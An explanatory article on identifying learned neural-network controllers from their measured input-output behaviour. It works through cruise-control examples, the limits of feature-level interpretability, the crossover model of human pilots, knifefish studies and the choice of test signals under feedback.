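# System identification of learned controllers whose internal workings cannot be interpreted

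## What is system identification, and why apply it to a learned controller?

System identification is the branch of control engineering that builds mathematical models of dynamic systems from measurements of their inputs and outputs. A dynamic system, such as a car, a chemical reactor or a walking robot, is one whose behaviour depends on its past as well as on what acts on it now. The engineer feeds in a known input, records the output, and looks for an equation that links the two. Many equations usually fit a given recording. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Control-Oriented System Identification* that the useful ones also generalise to inputs not used in the fit.

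The same methods apply when part of the system is a neural network. A network may make a robot walk reliably even though nobody, including its designers, can say what its internal quantities represent. An engineer can still identify the system by measuring how the robot responds, such as how quickly it speeds up on command, how far a push displaces it, and whether it steadies itself afterward.

### Plant, controller and closed loop

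Take a car with cruise control. Engineers call the thing under control the plant (here the car) and the rule that chooses its inputs the controller. Let x(t) be the car's speed at second t, in metres per second above a cruising speed of 20, and let u(t) be the pedal position above the one that holds 20. A simple model of the plant is

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t).

If a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, drag removes a tenth of any excess speed each second, and each unit of extra pedal adds half a metre per second. The model is linear, meaning that responses add up and scale with the input, and time-invariant, meaning that a and b stay the same. The speed x is the state, the quantity that, together with future inputs, determines what happens next. A robot needs many such quantities, so a and b become matrices, but the equation keeps the same form.

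The simplest controller presses the pedal in proportion to the shortfall: u(t) = k(r(t) − x(t)), where r is the commanded speed and k a number the engineer picks. Putting this into the plant equation gives

x(t+1) = (a − bk) x(t) + bk r(t).

This is the closed loop, in which the plant and controller respond to each other. A loop is stable if the effect of a disturbance dies away, which here requires a − bk to lie between −1 and 1. With k = 1, a − bk is 0.4, and a disturbance shrinks by 60% every second. With k = 4, a − bk is −1.1, and the controller overcorrects, so the error in speed changes sign and grows by 10% every second. The car is stable on its own and the controller is one line of arithmetic, but the two together can be unstable, so a study of the controller alone can miss what matters most about it.

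Engineers often write a linear model like this one as a transfer function, a formula that gives the model's output for any input. The Z transform turns each sequence of measurements into a function of a complex variable z, and shifting a sequence one second forward becomes multiplication by z. If the car starts at its cruising speed, the plant equation becomes zX = aX + bU, so X = [b/(z − a)]U. The transfer function is b/(z − a), and its pole is z = a, where the denominator is zero. The closed loop has its pole at a − bk. A linear system that updates in discrete steps is stable when all its poles have magnitude less than one.

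The transfer function also gives the frequency response, which is how much the system amplifies and delays a sine wave at each frequency. For very slow pedal movements, the car's amplification is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so one extra unit of pedal, held long enough, raises the speed by five metres per second. If the driver instead switches the pedal between two positions every second, the amplification falls to 0.5/1.9, or about 0.26, so the car smooths out rapid pedal changes.

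### When the controller is a neural network

A neural network, which is a long chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, can replace k(r − x). A training algorithm sets its weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. In reinforcement learning, the network (usually called a policy) acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour actions that earn more reward over time. In imitation learning, people or other controllers demonstrate the task, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's actions match the demonstrated ones. A known weakness of imitation learning, mentioned in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026), is that small errors in action compound over a long task.

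The inputs and outputs of such networks vary a good deal. The policy in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026), which drives a simulated running robot, receives the robot's state and returns an action. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent trained on 250 million moves of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent receives an 8-by-8 board with seven numbers for each square and moves up, down, left or right. Vision-language-action policies, which are among the largest of these networks, take a camera image and an instruction in words and return movements for a robot arm and its gripper.

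Some of these networks also have memory. The Sokoban agent carries internal values from one move to the next, so the same board can lead to different actions. Control theory usually handles this by counting the controller's memory as part of the state of the whole loop, but finding a model small enough to use is harder.

### The identification cycle

In the car example, suppose nobody knows a and b. The engineer first chooses a test signal, which is an input meant to show how the system behaves. Here it is two seconds of extra pedal, one second at the holding position, and one second of reduced pedal. The recording, with invented numbers, looks like this.

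| Second t | Speed x(t) | Pedal u(t) | Next speed x(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | −2 | 0.6 |

Next comes the model class, the family of equations among which the engineer will search. Here it is x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t), with two unknowns. Four rows give four equations, and because wind and bumps disturb the car, no single pair of values satisfies all of them. Least squares picks the pair that makes the sum of the squared errors, (x(t+1) − a x(t) − b u(t))², as small as possible. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero leaves two equations, whose coefficients are sums of products from the table:

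7.71 a − 1.2 b = 6.34

−1.2 a + 12 b = 4.8

The second equation gives b = 0.4 + 0.1a. Substituting this into the first equation gives a ≈ 0.899 and b ≈ 0.490. The car that produced the recording had a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, with disturbances of up to 0.1 metres per second. The estimates are this close partly by luck, since the usual formula for the uncertainty of a fit gives about 0.04 for a and 0.03 for b. More samples would reduce both uncertainties. The choice of signal also matters, and there is a theory of how to choose it. If the driver had never moved the pedal, we could not have estimated b from any amount of data.

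The last step is validation on new data. The engineer starts again from the cruising speed and holds the pedal at 1 for three seconds. The model, using its own earlier predictions instead of measured values, gives 0.49, 0.93 and 1.33. The measured values are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.3. The worst error is 0.07, no bigger than the disturbances, so the model passes for inputs of this kind. If it had failed, the engineer would have gone back and chosen a richer model class or a better test signal, which is why textbooks draw the procedure as a cycle.

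The neural network now controls the pedal. The engineer varies the commanded speed r, records x, and fits x(t+1) = α x(t) + β r(t). If the fit gives α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, the network is behaving like the proportional controller with k = β/b = 1, since b is already known to be about 0.5. These two numbers summarise the behaviour of a network that may have many thousands of weights, but only near 20 metres per second and for commands like those in the test. They don't show how the network computes its actions.

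### Why not read the network itself?

The obvious alternative to system identification is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network carries out, usually by naming what its internal units represent. An early obstacle is that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, lists this among the field's main difficulties.

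The most popular remedy in recent years has been the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to reconstruct each vector h of the first network's internal activity as a weighted sum of learned directions, h ≈ c + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …, in which almost all the weights αᵢ are zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the αᵢ. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will correspond to one thing a person can name, such as "gripper about to close".

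Reading the internals has had successes, and some of the best concern learned controllers. Bush and colleagues guessed that the Sokoban agent might represent, for every square, whether and in which direction it would later push a box off that square. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from internal activity, and these recovered such plans far better than probes that saw only the board. For more convincing evidence, they built levels with a short and a long solution and wrote the long route into the agent's plan by adding the probes' directions to its activity. When they did this at the last layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions of similar size.

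Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to study the weights of a network with the same architecture. They found channels that hold the planned path and weights that extend a path square by square from boxes and from targets. Strengthening those weights by a factor of 1.4 let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 one, which is hard to explain unless they had the mechanism roughly right. They could not label 21 of the network's 96 channels, however. Sokoban is also a favorable case, because the network's layout mirrors the board and a researcher knows which square to look at.

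Results for sparse autoencoders have been more disappointing. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether they could help detect harmful requests to a language model, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training data. A linear probe on the model's raw activity was nearly perfect. A probe restricted to one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data, and one with about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new disguises. The team gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but stressed that the tool was still useful, for instance for finding flaws in datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a separate study of probing, also found no consistent gain over simple baselines.

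Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind test gives little evidence about whether the features are real, because even a perfect decomposition into human concepts might not make sparse probes generalise better. That seems logically right. The team replied that it had changed its mind because failed applications and known defects had accumulated, and that this experiment was one of several reasons. By December 2025 the change had widened. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards work whose progress can be measured on tasks.

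Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether the features are real in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, all four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored about as well as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted editing of the model's behaviour). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with language models whose own weights are random. A feature with a plausible name and a good score may therefore reflect the method more than the network.

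Even with better autoencoders, many different explanations could fit the same network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). It was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. They found 85 sub-networks that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, each of which could be interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 consistent ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The field's own criteria gave no basis for choosing among these explanations.

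Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may exaggerate the problem, and training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. They also raise the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts behaviour and lets people control it. People who accept this view judge explanations largely by the responses they predict, as engineers already do with identified models.

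Most of this evidence comes from language models and toy models. The evidence for robots is mixed and changing quickly. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five vision-language-action policies. In one of them, π0.5, replacing the internal activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction cut the robot's success rate from 89.9% to 3.3% when the autoencoder worked on an average over the policy's 50 action positions, even though the reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variance. Apparently, a small error inside a network can cause a large error in closed-loop behavior. Treating each position separately avoided the collapse.

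The same study's most informative result did not depend on naming features. Grant and colleagues recorded the internal activity of π0.5 during one task and injected it while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm retraced the path of the recorded task. They also replayed recorded activity on a physical arm after moving the object 10–15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm grasped once and released at the recorded position, closing on a wrong block or on empty air. This helps explain why policies that succeed over 90% of the time on a benchmark fail when someone shifts an object by a few centimetres. The experiment resembles system identification in that it applies a known input and records the response, but the input enters halfway through the network.

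Ahmed and colleagues offer the strongest recent case for named features. Earlier work had found that most features in such policies memorised particular episodes, and *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions that a policy can succeed without forming clean, transferable concepts. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the memorisation result to the method. They fitted the autoencoder position by position and kept a name only if it still held on new episodes. In the policy OpenVLA, forcing a named feature on moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π0.5, the arm moved along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Forcing on the feature named for +x motion cut the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06. The features detected failing tasks well, but the written diagnosis gave the right type of failure in only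 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to gaps in their list of concepts.

Feature-level interpretation can work, sometimes impressively, but nobody can count on it for a given controller, which is enough to justify a method that does not depend on it. Even when interpretation succeeds, researchers rely on interventions and measured behaviour to confirm the labels they give to features.

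### Describing, predicting, bounding and certifying

People may fit a model to a controller for very different purposes, as the cruise control example shows, and evidence that is sufficient for one purpose can be worthless for another.

A description summarises observed behaviour. For example, a good fit to the recording supports the description "Near 20 metres per second, the network acts like a proportional controller with k = 1".

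Prediction means saying what will happen under inputs that are not in the recording. The three-second validation run tested this for the car. Its worst error was 0.07, which is evidence about the errors to expect on similar runs, but weaker evidence about the errors to expect on a mountain road.

To bound a quantity is to give a limit that holds for every input in a specified set. No finite number of test runs can establish a bound without further assumptions, because the next run might be worse. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 exactly, and disturbances never exceed 0.1 metres per second in any second, then the model's error can never exceed 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …, which sums to 1 metre per second. This limit is more than ten times the worst error in the validation run, and it is guaranteed only if both assumptions are true.

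Certifying a closed loop means proving, under listed assumptions, that it has some property such as stability. Suppose the engineer can justify the claim that a lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. With k = 1, the pole a − bk then lies between 0.25 and 0.55, so the loop is stable for every car in that range. If a neural network controls the pedal, the engineer must also limit how far its output can differ from k(r − x). That limit can come from further assumptions about the network's responses or, where the weights are available, from analysing them.

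A good fit does not guarantee that a controller will be stable. With k = 3.5, the fitted values of a and b put the pole at about −0.82, which is stable. But the stated ranges also allow a = 0.85 and b = 0.6. A car with those values would have its pole at −1.25, and its speed would swing further from the target every second.

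## How has the method worked on human pilots and animals?

Long before they had neural networks, engineers had to deal with a learned controller they could not interpret, the human pilot. A pilot acquires skill through practice, usually cannot explain it in detail, and closes a feedback loop around an aircraft that someone else has to design. In a 1930 report of the Aeronautical Research Committee, W. L. Crowley and Sylvia Skan called a mathematical study of the pilot and aircraft together almost impossible. They argued that a pilot who has found the best way to fly one aircraft will change methods on the next.

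During the Second World War, the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin studied gunners in England who aimed a power-driven gun. He hoped that the relationship between the error they saw and the movement they made would be roughly linear. It was close enough to linear to start three decades of measurement, which *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) reviews.

### The tracking task

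In the standard experiment, called compensatory tracking, a person watches a dot on a screen and moves a stick to keep the dot on a fixed mark. The dot's distance from the mark is the error e, the difference between a target signal the experimenter supplies and the position of a simulated vehicle (the plant). The display shows nothing else, so the person can respond only to the error. The target has to look random, or people learn to anticipate it. A sum of about ten sine waves looks random enough, and it concentrates the signal at known frequencies, where the response is easy to measure.

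At each of those frequencies, the analyst calculates how much the person amplifies and delays the error when turning it into stick movement. The result is the describing function, the best linear approximation of a nonlinear operator for that kind of input. A different input or plant requires a new describing function. The part of the stick movement that the approximation doesn't explain is called the remnant.

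Taylor (1967), in *A Comparison of Human Response Modeling in the Time and Frequency Domains*, reports that linear models typically accounted for 65–90% of the power (the mean square) of a pilot's output over a four-minute run. The rest is the remnant. To find out what it consisted of, Taylor compared the spectrum of a pilot's output with the spectrum of an average over repeated runs. Averaging cancels random movements but keeps any response that repeats, whether linear or not. In the example analysed, 91.7% of the power was linear, 4.5% random and 3.8% nonlinear or of some other type. Adding a cubic term to the pilot model gained only a few percent.

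McRuer and Krendel reach a similar view because the remnant's spectrum is smooth, without the sharp lines that a strong nonlinearity would produce. They attribute most of the remnant to random moment-to-moment changes in the pilot's gain and delay. If they are right, a better deterministic model could not have explained much of it.

These percentages depend on how much freedom the analyst gives the model. If the describing function can take any value at every frequency, it fits the pilot's entire output, including noise, and the remnant appears to be zero. In one of Taylor's recordings, smoothing the estimates across neighbouring frequencies lowered a measure of linear fit from 1.0 to 0.91.

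### The crossover model

The cruise-control car updated once a second, but a pilot moves the stick continuously, so the formulas use ω, the frequency of a sine wave in radians per second (2π radians make one cycle). At each ω, the frequency response is a complex number whose size is the amplification and whose angle is the shift in timing, measured as part of a cycle. If the stick sets the plant's velocity, the plant's position is the running total, or integral, of the stick movement. For a sine wave, integration divides the size by ω and adds a quarter-cycle (90-degree) lag. The expression K/(jω), where j is the square root of −1, represents both effects. A pure delay of τ seconds multiplies the response by exp(−jωτ), which leaves the size unchanged and adds a lag of ωτ radians.

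McRuer and Krendel began with recordings of a professional instructor pilot controlling several simulated plants. They shifted the traces in time by eye until the stick movement matched some simple function of the error.

| What the stick sets | Plant response | What the stick movement followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | K | Integral of the error | 0.18 s (another, less practised person) |
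| Velocity | K/(jω) | The error itself | 0.14 s |
| Velocity, plus a drift that grows with distance | K/(jω − 2) | The error itself | 0.07 s |
| Acceleration | K/(jω)² | Rate of change of the error | 0.43 s |

The people in this table behave quite differently from row to row, just as Crowley and Skan expected. But multiply each person's response by the plant's, and nearly the same thing comes out every time (in the drifting case, only at frequencies well above 2 radians per second). If Yp is the pilot's describing function and Yc the plant's response, then

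Yp Yc ≈ ω_c exp(−jωτ)/(jω).

This is the crossover model. It has two parameters, the effective delay τ and the crossover frequency ω_c, at which the product has magnitude one. The loop corrects errors strongly at frequencies well below ω_c, so the plant follows the target there, but feedback has almost no effect at frequencies well above ω_c.

Pilots end up here because they want small errors without oscillation, and the delay leaves them few ways to get both. A correction that comes around the loop half a cycle (180 degrees) late adds to the error instead of cancelling it. The amplification around the loop must therefore fall below one before the lag reaches 180 degrees.

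If pilot and plant together act as a single integration, they amplify slow errors a great deal and add only 90 degrees of phase lag, which leaves another 90 degrees for the delay before the loop becomes unstable. If they instead amplified every frequency equally, with a delay, the amplification would have to stay below one, and the loop would leave more than half of even the slowest target movement uncorrected. If the pilot of an acceleration plant pushed the stick in proportion to the error, the plant's two integrations would add 180 degrees of lag, and any delay would make the loop unstable. To produce a single integration, the pilot has to smooth the error for a position plant and anticipate it for an acceleration plant.

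If ω_c is 4 radians per second and τ is 0.2 seconds, the integration contributes 90 degrees of lag at the crossover frequency and the delay adds 0.8 radians, or 46 degrees. The total lag is 136 degrees, which is 44 degrees short of 180. This difference is the phase margin, equal to π/2 − ω_cτ in radians. If the pilot reacts more strongly, ω_c rises and the margin shrinks. The margin reaches zero at ω_c = π/(2 × 0.2), or about 7.9 radians per second, where the loop oscillates by itself about 1.25 times a second.

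Another rule of thumb is that the mean squared error is about (1/3)(ω_i/ω_c)² of the target's mean square, if the target's power is spread evenly up to a frequency ω_i well below ω_c. With ω_i = 1 and ω_c = 4, the typical error is 14% of the typical target movement. Raising ω_c to 6 would cut this to about 10%, but the phase margin would drop to 21 degrees. The rule leaves out the remnant, so real errors are larger.

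### How well it fits

Proper spectral analysis supports the pattern in the hand-matched traces. For targets with frequencies up to 2.5 radians per second, McRuer and Krendel give a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds for the velocity plant. The figures are 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds for the acceleration plant, and 4.9 radians per second and 0.13 seconds for the drifting plant. (The 0.07 seconds in the table is best treated as rough.) By the formula above, the phase margin is about 41 degrees for the velocity plant and 29 for the acceleration plant. Having to anticipate adds to the pilot's delay, which makes the loop slower and closer to oscillation. Measurements from different laboratories agree reasonably well.

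The model describes amplification better than timing, and it is inaccurate at frequencies far from crossover. The errors far from crossover are less important because the plant follows the target almost regardless of the exact value of Yp Yc when that product is very large, and the loop has little effect when it is very small.

Two further findings help explain why the model works. When experimenters make the stick more sensitive, pilots reduce their own gain to compensate, and ω_c stays the same. When one pilot repeats the task with a velocity or acceleration plant, the describing function varies widely from run to run at low frequencies but hardly at all around crossover. Pilots also have consistent personal styles at low frequencies, where style doesn't affect their performance. Their behavior is much more regular where irregularity would hurt performance.

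Engineers working on real aircraft used the model to help trace the causes of pilot-induced oscillations, in which a pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft swinging. The causes included oversensitive controls and limits on how fast the elevator could move. Engineers also used the model to explain why pilots landing on carriers sometimes could not slow their descent, to compare displays and stabilising systems at the design stage, and to decide which simulator experiments were worth running.

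The theory also helped predict pilots' opinions of aircraft, since pilots give poor ratings to aircraft that demand a lot of anticipation. Experimenters also used the theory to test people. They gradually made a simulated plant more unstable until the subject lost control, then used the level of instability at that point to estimate the subject's delay. Laboratories used this test to study the effects of alcohol, drugs, fatigue and noise.

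McRuer and Krendel, who had developed much of the theory, saw no critical research questions left for most practical uses of these models. They may be right about prediction, but the crossover model does not bound what a particular pilot might do in the next ten seconds, so it could not certify that a loop would stay stable.

### Where it breaks down

The model assumes a random-looking target with steady statistics, a plant that does not change, and an operator whose average behaviour is stable. It also needs at least 5–10 seconds of data to be meaningful. The measurements came from well-trained, motivated people giving the task their full attention. The fit can be very poor when these conditions change.

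A pursuit display shows the target and the plant's position separately, so that the pilot can respond to the target directly as well as to the error. Let Yi be the response to the target and Ye the response to the error. A pilot who knows the plant well can make Yi close to 1/Yc, and the plant then follows the target with hardly any error left to correct. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the pilot sees only the error will calculate

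apparent Yp = (Yi + Ye)/(1 − Yc Yi).

As Yi approaches 1/Yc, the denominator approaches zero and the pilot's apparent gain becomes very large, even though the pilot may be moving the stick gently. The type of display also doesn't establish whether people use the direct route. In one experiment with a velocity plant, people given a pursuit display hardly used it. To separate the two responses, experimenters had to choose tasks in which one dominated, assume a form for one of them, or add a second, independent disturbance to the loop.

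Predictable targets cause a similar problem. People can follow a single sine wave with almost no lag, even at frequencies where their usual delay should be obvious. McRuer and Krendel reproduce a recording of a person who kept generating the wave after the display had gone blank. The person could see no error, so no describing function from error to stick could explain the stick movement.

Skilled pilots use another strategy when the target jumps. They push the stick hard to one side, often hard to the other, before returning to continuous tracking. This is close to the fastest possible correction for a stick with limited travel. A linear model does not fit these movements, because they do not grow in proportion to the jump. Pilots also make some of these pulses during steady tracking when the stick controls acceleration. If the plant suddenly changes from position control to acceleration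 control, pilots detect the change and begin to correct within about a second, but oscillations of 6–20 seconds are not uncommon while they adjust.

Pilots can also lower their gain when the plant hasn't changed. If the target moves too fast, reacting more strongly makes the error larger, so pilots reduce their gain until ω_c is far below its usual value. Gain also falls when they have to watch several instruments or don't care about small errors. McRuer and Krendel offer separate models for several of these cases, but concede that nobody fully understood when pilots switch between strategies. This is probably the most serious gap for predicting a learned controller, because an accurate model of each strategy is not much use if we don't know which one is active.

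### Swapping controllers between fish

Researchers cannot change an animal's body at will, as they can a pilot's plant in a simulator, but individuals of one species differ enough to allow a related experiment. In *Variability in locomotor dynamics reveals the critical role of feedback*, Uyanik, Sefati and colleagues (2020) studied the glass knifefish, a weakly electric fish that hides in a refuge and swims back and forth to stay inside when the refuge moves. They filmed three fish from below while moving the refuge, a 15-centimetre tube, by a millimetre either way at 0.55, 0.95 and 2.05 cycles per second.

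Tracking data alone would have given them only the closed loop. To separate body from brain they needed a signal in between, and the knifefish happens to provide one. It swims with a long ribbon fin along its belly, sending one wave backward from the head end and another forward from the tail end. The point where the waves meet moves as the fish adjusts its thrust. Uyanik and colleagues marked this point by hand 18,000 times and treated its position u as the controller's output. For the plant they used a simple equation of motion,

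mass × acceleration + damping × velocity = k × u,

and fitted k and the damping, relative to the mass, for each fish.

The fitted plants differed about twofold between fish, while the parameters describing how each fish tracked the refuge varied by only 15–20%. If P is the plant's response and G is the closed-loop response from refuge to fish, the controller must be C = G/((1 − G)P). The researchers calculated C for each fish and then, in simulation, paired each fish's controller with the other two fishes' bodies. The responses of the six mismatched pairs varied less than the real fish's behaviour. When the researchers removed the feedback connection, the variation below about 1 cycle per second rose well above that of the real fish.

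Uyanik and colleagues conclude that the fish rely on feedback rather than on a controller precisely tuned to the body. The simulations support this, but the test was fairly lenient. It used only three fish, and the benchmark for real behaviour included the scatter between single trials, whereas each fish's model was a single fit to its data. The researchers also calculated the controllers from plant models instead of measuring them directly, so any error in a plant model also affects the calculated controller.

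The published fit to all three fish together also gives an estimate of the benefit of feedback. A small proportional change in the loop, PC, changes the tracking response, G, by that proportion times the magnitude of 1 − G. On this fit, a 10% change in PC changes G by about 5.5% at the lowest test frequency, 8% at the middle one and 12% at the highest. Feedback therefore modestly reduces the effect of differences in the body on slow tracking, but slightly increases it for fast movements.

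### What the regularity depended on

In the pilot studies, the product of the pilot's response and the vehicle's response was simple and stayed much the same across vehicles. The pilot could act as an integrator, a plain gain or an anticipator depending on the vehicle, so a describing function measured on one vehicle would have been a poor guide to the pilot's behavior on another. An engineer who knew the new vehicle's response could still predict the pilot's fairly well by dividing the crossover model, which describes the product, by the vehicle's response.

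Pilots produce similar behaviour across plants by adjusting to each one, whereas the simulated fish did so by tolerating a plant that did not suit them. Such tolerance has limits, since a pilot's plain-gain response to a velocity plant would make the loop unstable if it were used unchanged on an acceleration plant. The swaps between fish were harmless partly because all three bodies followed the same kind of equation and differed only in its parameter values.

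Several features of the pilot experiments made such a simple law possible. The operators had one goal, which the experimenter knew, and one error signal to act on. They had practised until their performance stopped changing. Their delay was long enough, relative to the speed of the task, that only one kind of loop worked well near crossover, so everyone who became good at the task had to learn it.

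A trained neural network may share some of these features, but engineers cannot assume that it does. It may receive dozens of measurements at once, including the command itself, which a pilot also sees on a pursuit display. If its weights are frozen after training, it may be unable to adjust to a changed plant the way pilots adjusted to a more sensitive stick. Engineers therefore need to test any linear summary of a network experimentally. If the network makes a robot walk, for example, they need to repeat the test on each new body.

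## What should be measured, and with which test signals?

An engineer should decide which system to model before testing, because repeating a test on every new body takes time. For a learned walking controller, that system can be the controller alone, the plant (the robot's body), or the closed loop from command to movement. Each requires a different recording, and a good model of one can be useless as a model of another.

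### Controller, plant or closed loop

The controller is software, so an engineer can query it without a robot by supplying invented measurements and recording the resulting actions, as often as necessary and at no risk to anyone. If the network has no memory and takes 48 measurements, the engineer can find all its local gains at a chosen operating point with 49 queries, one at the point itself and one with each measurement changed slightly. The gains show which measurements drive the actions and how strongly, but not whether the robot will stay upright.

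Invented measurements can be physically impossible. A joint's speed is the rate at which its angle changes, so adding a sine wave to the measured angle without changing the speed to match describes a motion that no robot could make. The network will still output an action, but that action may have nothing to do with how the robot walks. It is usually safer to start from measurements recorded in normal operation and change them slightly.

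A plant model predicts what the robot would do under a different controller. Engineers need one to design a replacement controller or to build a simulator for training a policy. The closed-loop response is closer to what a user cares about, such as how quickly the robot reaches a commanded speed or how far a push displaces it, but it holds only for the particular controller and robot tested. Road tests of automated cars mostly measure this response, and quite different controller settings can produce nearly the same driving.

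With models of any two of these, an engineer can calculate the third, errors included, as in the knifefish study.

### How feedback hides the plant

Suppose a controller applies u(t) = −0.7x(t), and an engineer wants to find a and b in the plant x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) from a recording of normal operation. Here are three candidates.

| a | b | a − 0.7b | Behaviour with the controller switched off |
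|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 | Errors grow by 20% every step |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Errors shrink by 15% every step |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Errors halve every step (the controller has no effect) |

With the controller running, all three plants obey x(t+1) = 0.5x(t). Their recordings are identical, however long they run and even without noise, so no one could tell from them whether it was safe to switch the controller off. *Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems* (2017) makes the same point for plants with many states, and adds that knowing the feedback gains exactly doesn't help.

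The problem is worst when the controller performs well. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026), which studies linear controllers that minimise a quadratic cost, gives a case in which data from a nearly optimal controller lack the information needed to find the optimal one. The paper recommends adding a probing signal. Mao and He (2023), in *Unidentifiability of System Dynamics*, use the effect as a defence by designing controllers that keep an eavesdropper from identifying the plant.

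To separate the three plants, let the controller apply u(t) = −0.7x(t) + d(t), where a coin flip sets d to +0.2 or −0.2 at each step. Then

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + b d(t).

The response to d gives b, which is 1, 0.5 or 0, and a is then 0.5 + 0.7b. Changing the controller's gain halfway through would also work. With a gain of 0.5, the closed-loop coefficients become 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. A neural network is nonlinear, so u is not exactly proportional to x, and in theory data from its normal operation might be enough. But if the network is nearly linear in everyday use, that data will provide only weak evidence, so adding a signal is still sensible.

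### Where the test signal enters

The engineer may instead want to identify the controller, using recordings of the measurement x and the action u from a running robot. The obvious estimate is the ratio of u to x. For example, if a constant disturbance adds 1 to x at every step in the first plant in the table, the loop settles where x = 0.5x + 1, at x = 2. The action is then −1.4, so the ratio is −0.7, which is the controller's gain.

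Next, we remove the push and add a constant 1 to the controller's output. The state settles at 2 again, but the total action reaching the plant is now −1.4 + 1 = −0.4, so the ratio of action to state is −0.2. This ratio is the inverse of the plant and doesn't depend on the controller, because holding x steady in x = 1.2x + u takes u = −0.2x.

Real recordings usually mix both kinds of signal. Let C be the controller's frequency response and P the plant's. Suppose disturbances with power Φw and an independent test signal with power Φd both enter at the plant's input. A least-squares fit of action to measurement, done at one frequency, then gives

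(C Φw + (1/P) Φd)/(Φw + Φd).

If the two powers are equal and both signals vary slowly, the answer in this example is −0.45, which describes neither the controller nor the plant.

The same error can occur when identifying the plant. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (Evers, Voorhoeve and Oomen, 2020) derives the corresponding mixture for a plant with noisy measurements. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) shows that when noise is much stronger than the test signal, the fitted plant approaches the negative inverse of the controller. (The sign depends on whether the controller's formula already includes the minus of negative feedback.) An engineer who fits a plant model to routine operating data with little or no test signal may therefore get the controller's inverse instead of the plant.

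This problem is easy to avoid with software, though it was not with human pilots. If the log stores the network's own output before anything is added to it, the second experiment yields −1.4/2 = −0.7, the correct value. A complete log of the network's inputs and outputs removes this kind of confounding when identifying the controller, but outsiders who test a commercial robot or car usually don't have one.

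They can still compare two responses to a single signal that is independent of the noise. Adding 1 to the controller's output changed x by 2 and the total action by −0.4. Dividing the first change by the second gives −5, the correct response of this plant to slow inputs. Evers and colleagues recommend this method because the noise averages out of both responses. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) applies the same principle in the time domain, by keeping only the part of the plant's input that correlates with the injected signal.

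In *Identification of the Unstable Human Postural Control System*, Hwang, Agada and colleagues (2016) used such ratios to analyze the parts of human balance control separately, where disconnecting the controller would make the person fall. Motors pulled on each subject's waist and shoulders through weak springs, while a moving visual scene and vibrators on the Achilles tendons disturbed the senses. Because the pulls acted on the body, the researchers could use them to identify the nervous system's feedback. They used the sensory disturbances to identify the body's mechanics.

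The experiment needed two test signals of each kind because the model had two joints, with two muscle signals and two body angles. When the twenty subjects stood on a surface half the length of their feet, the timing of their trunk and leg movements changed sharply. The analysis traced this at least partly to the mechanics of standing, which could not have been identified as a cause from the movements alone. By the same rule, identifying a robot's controller from outside would require as many independent disturbances as the controller has measurements.

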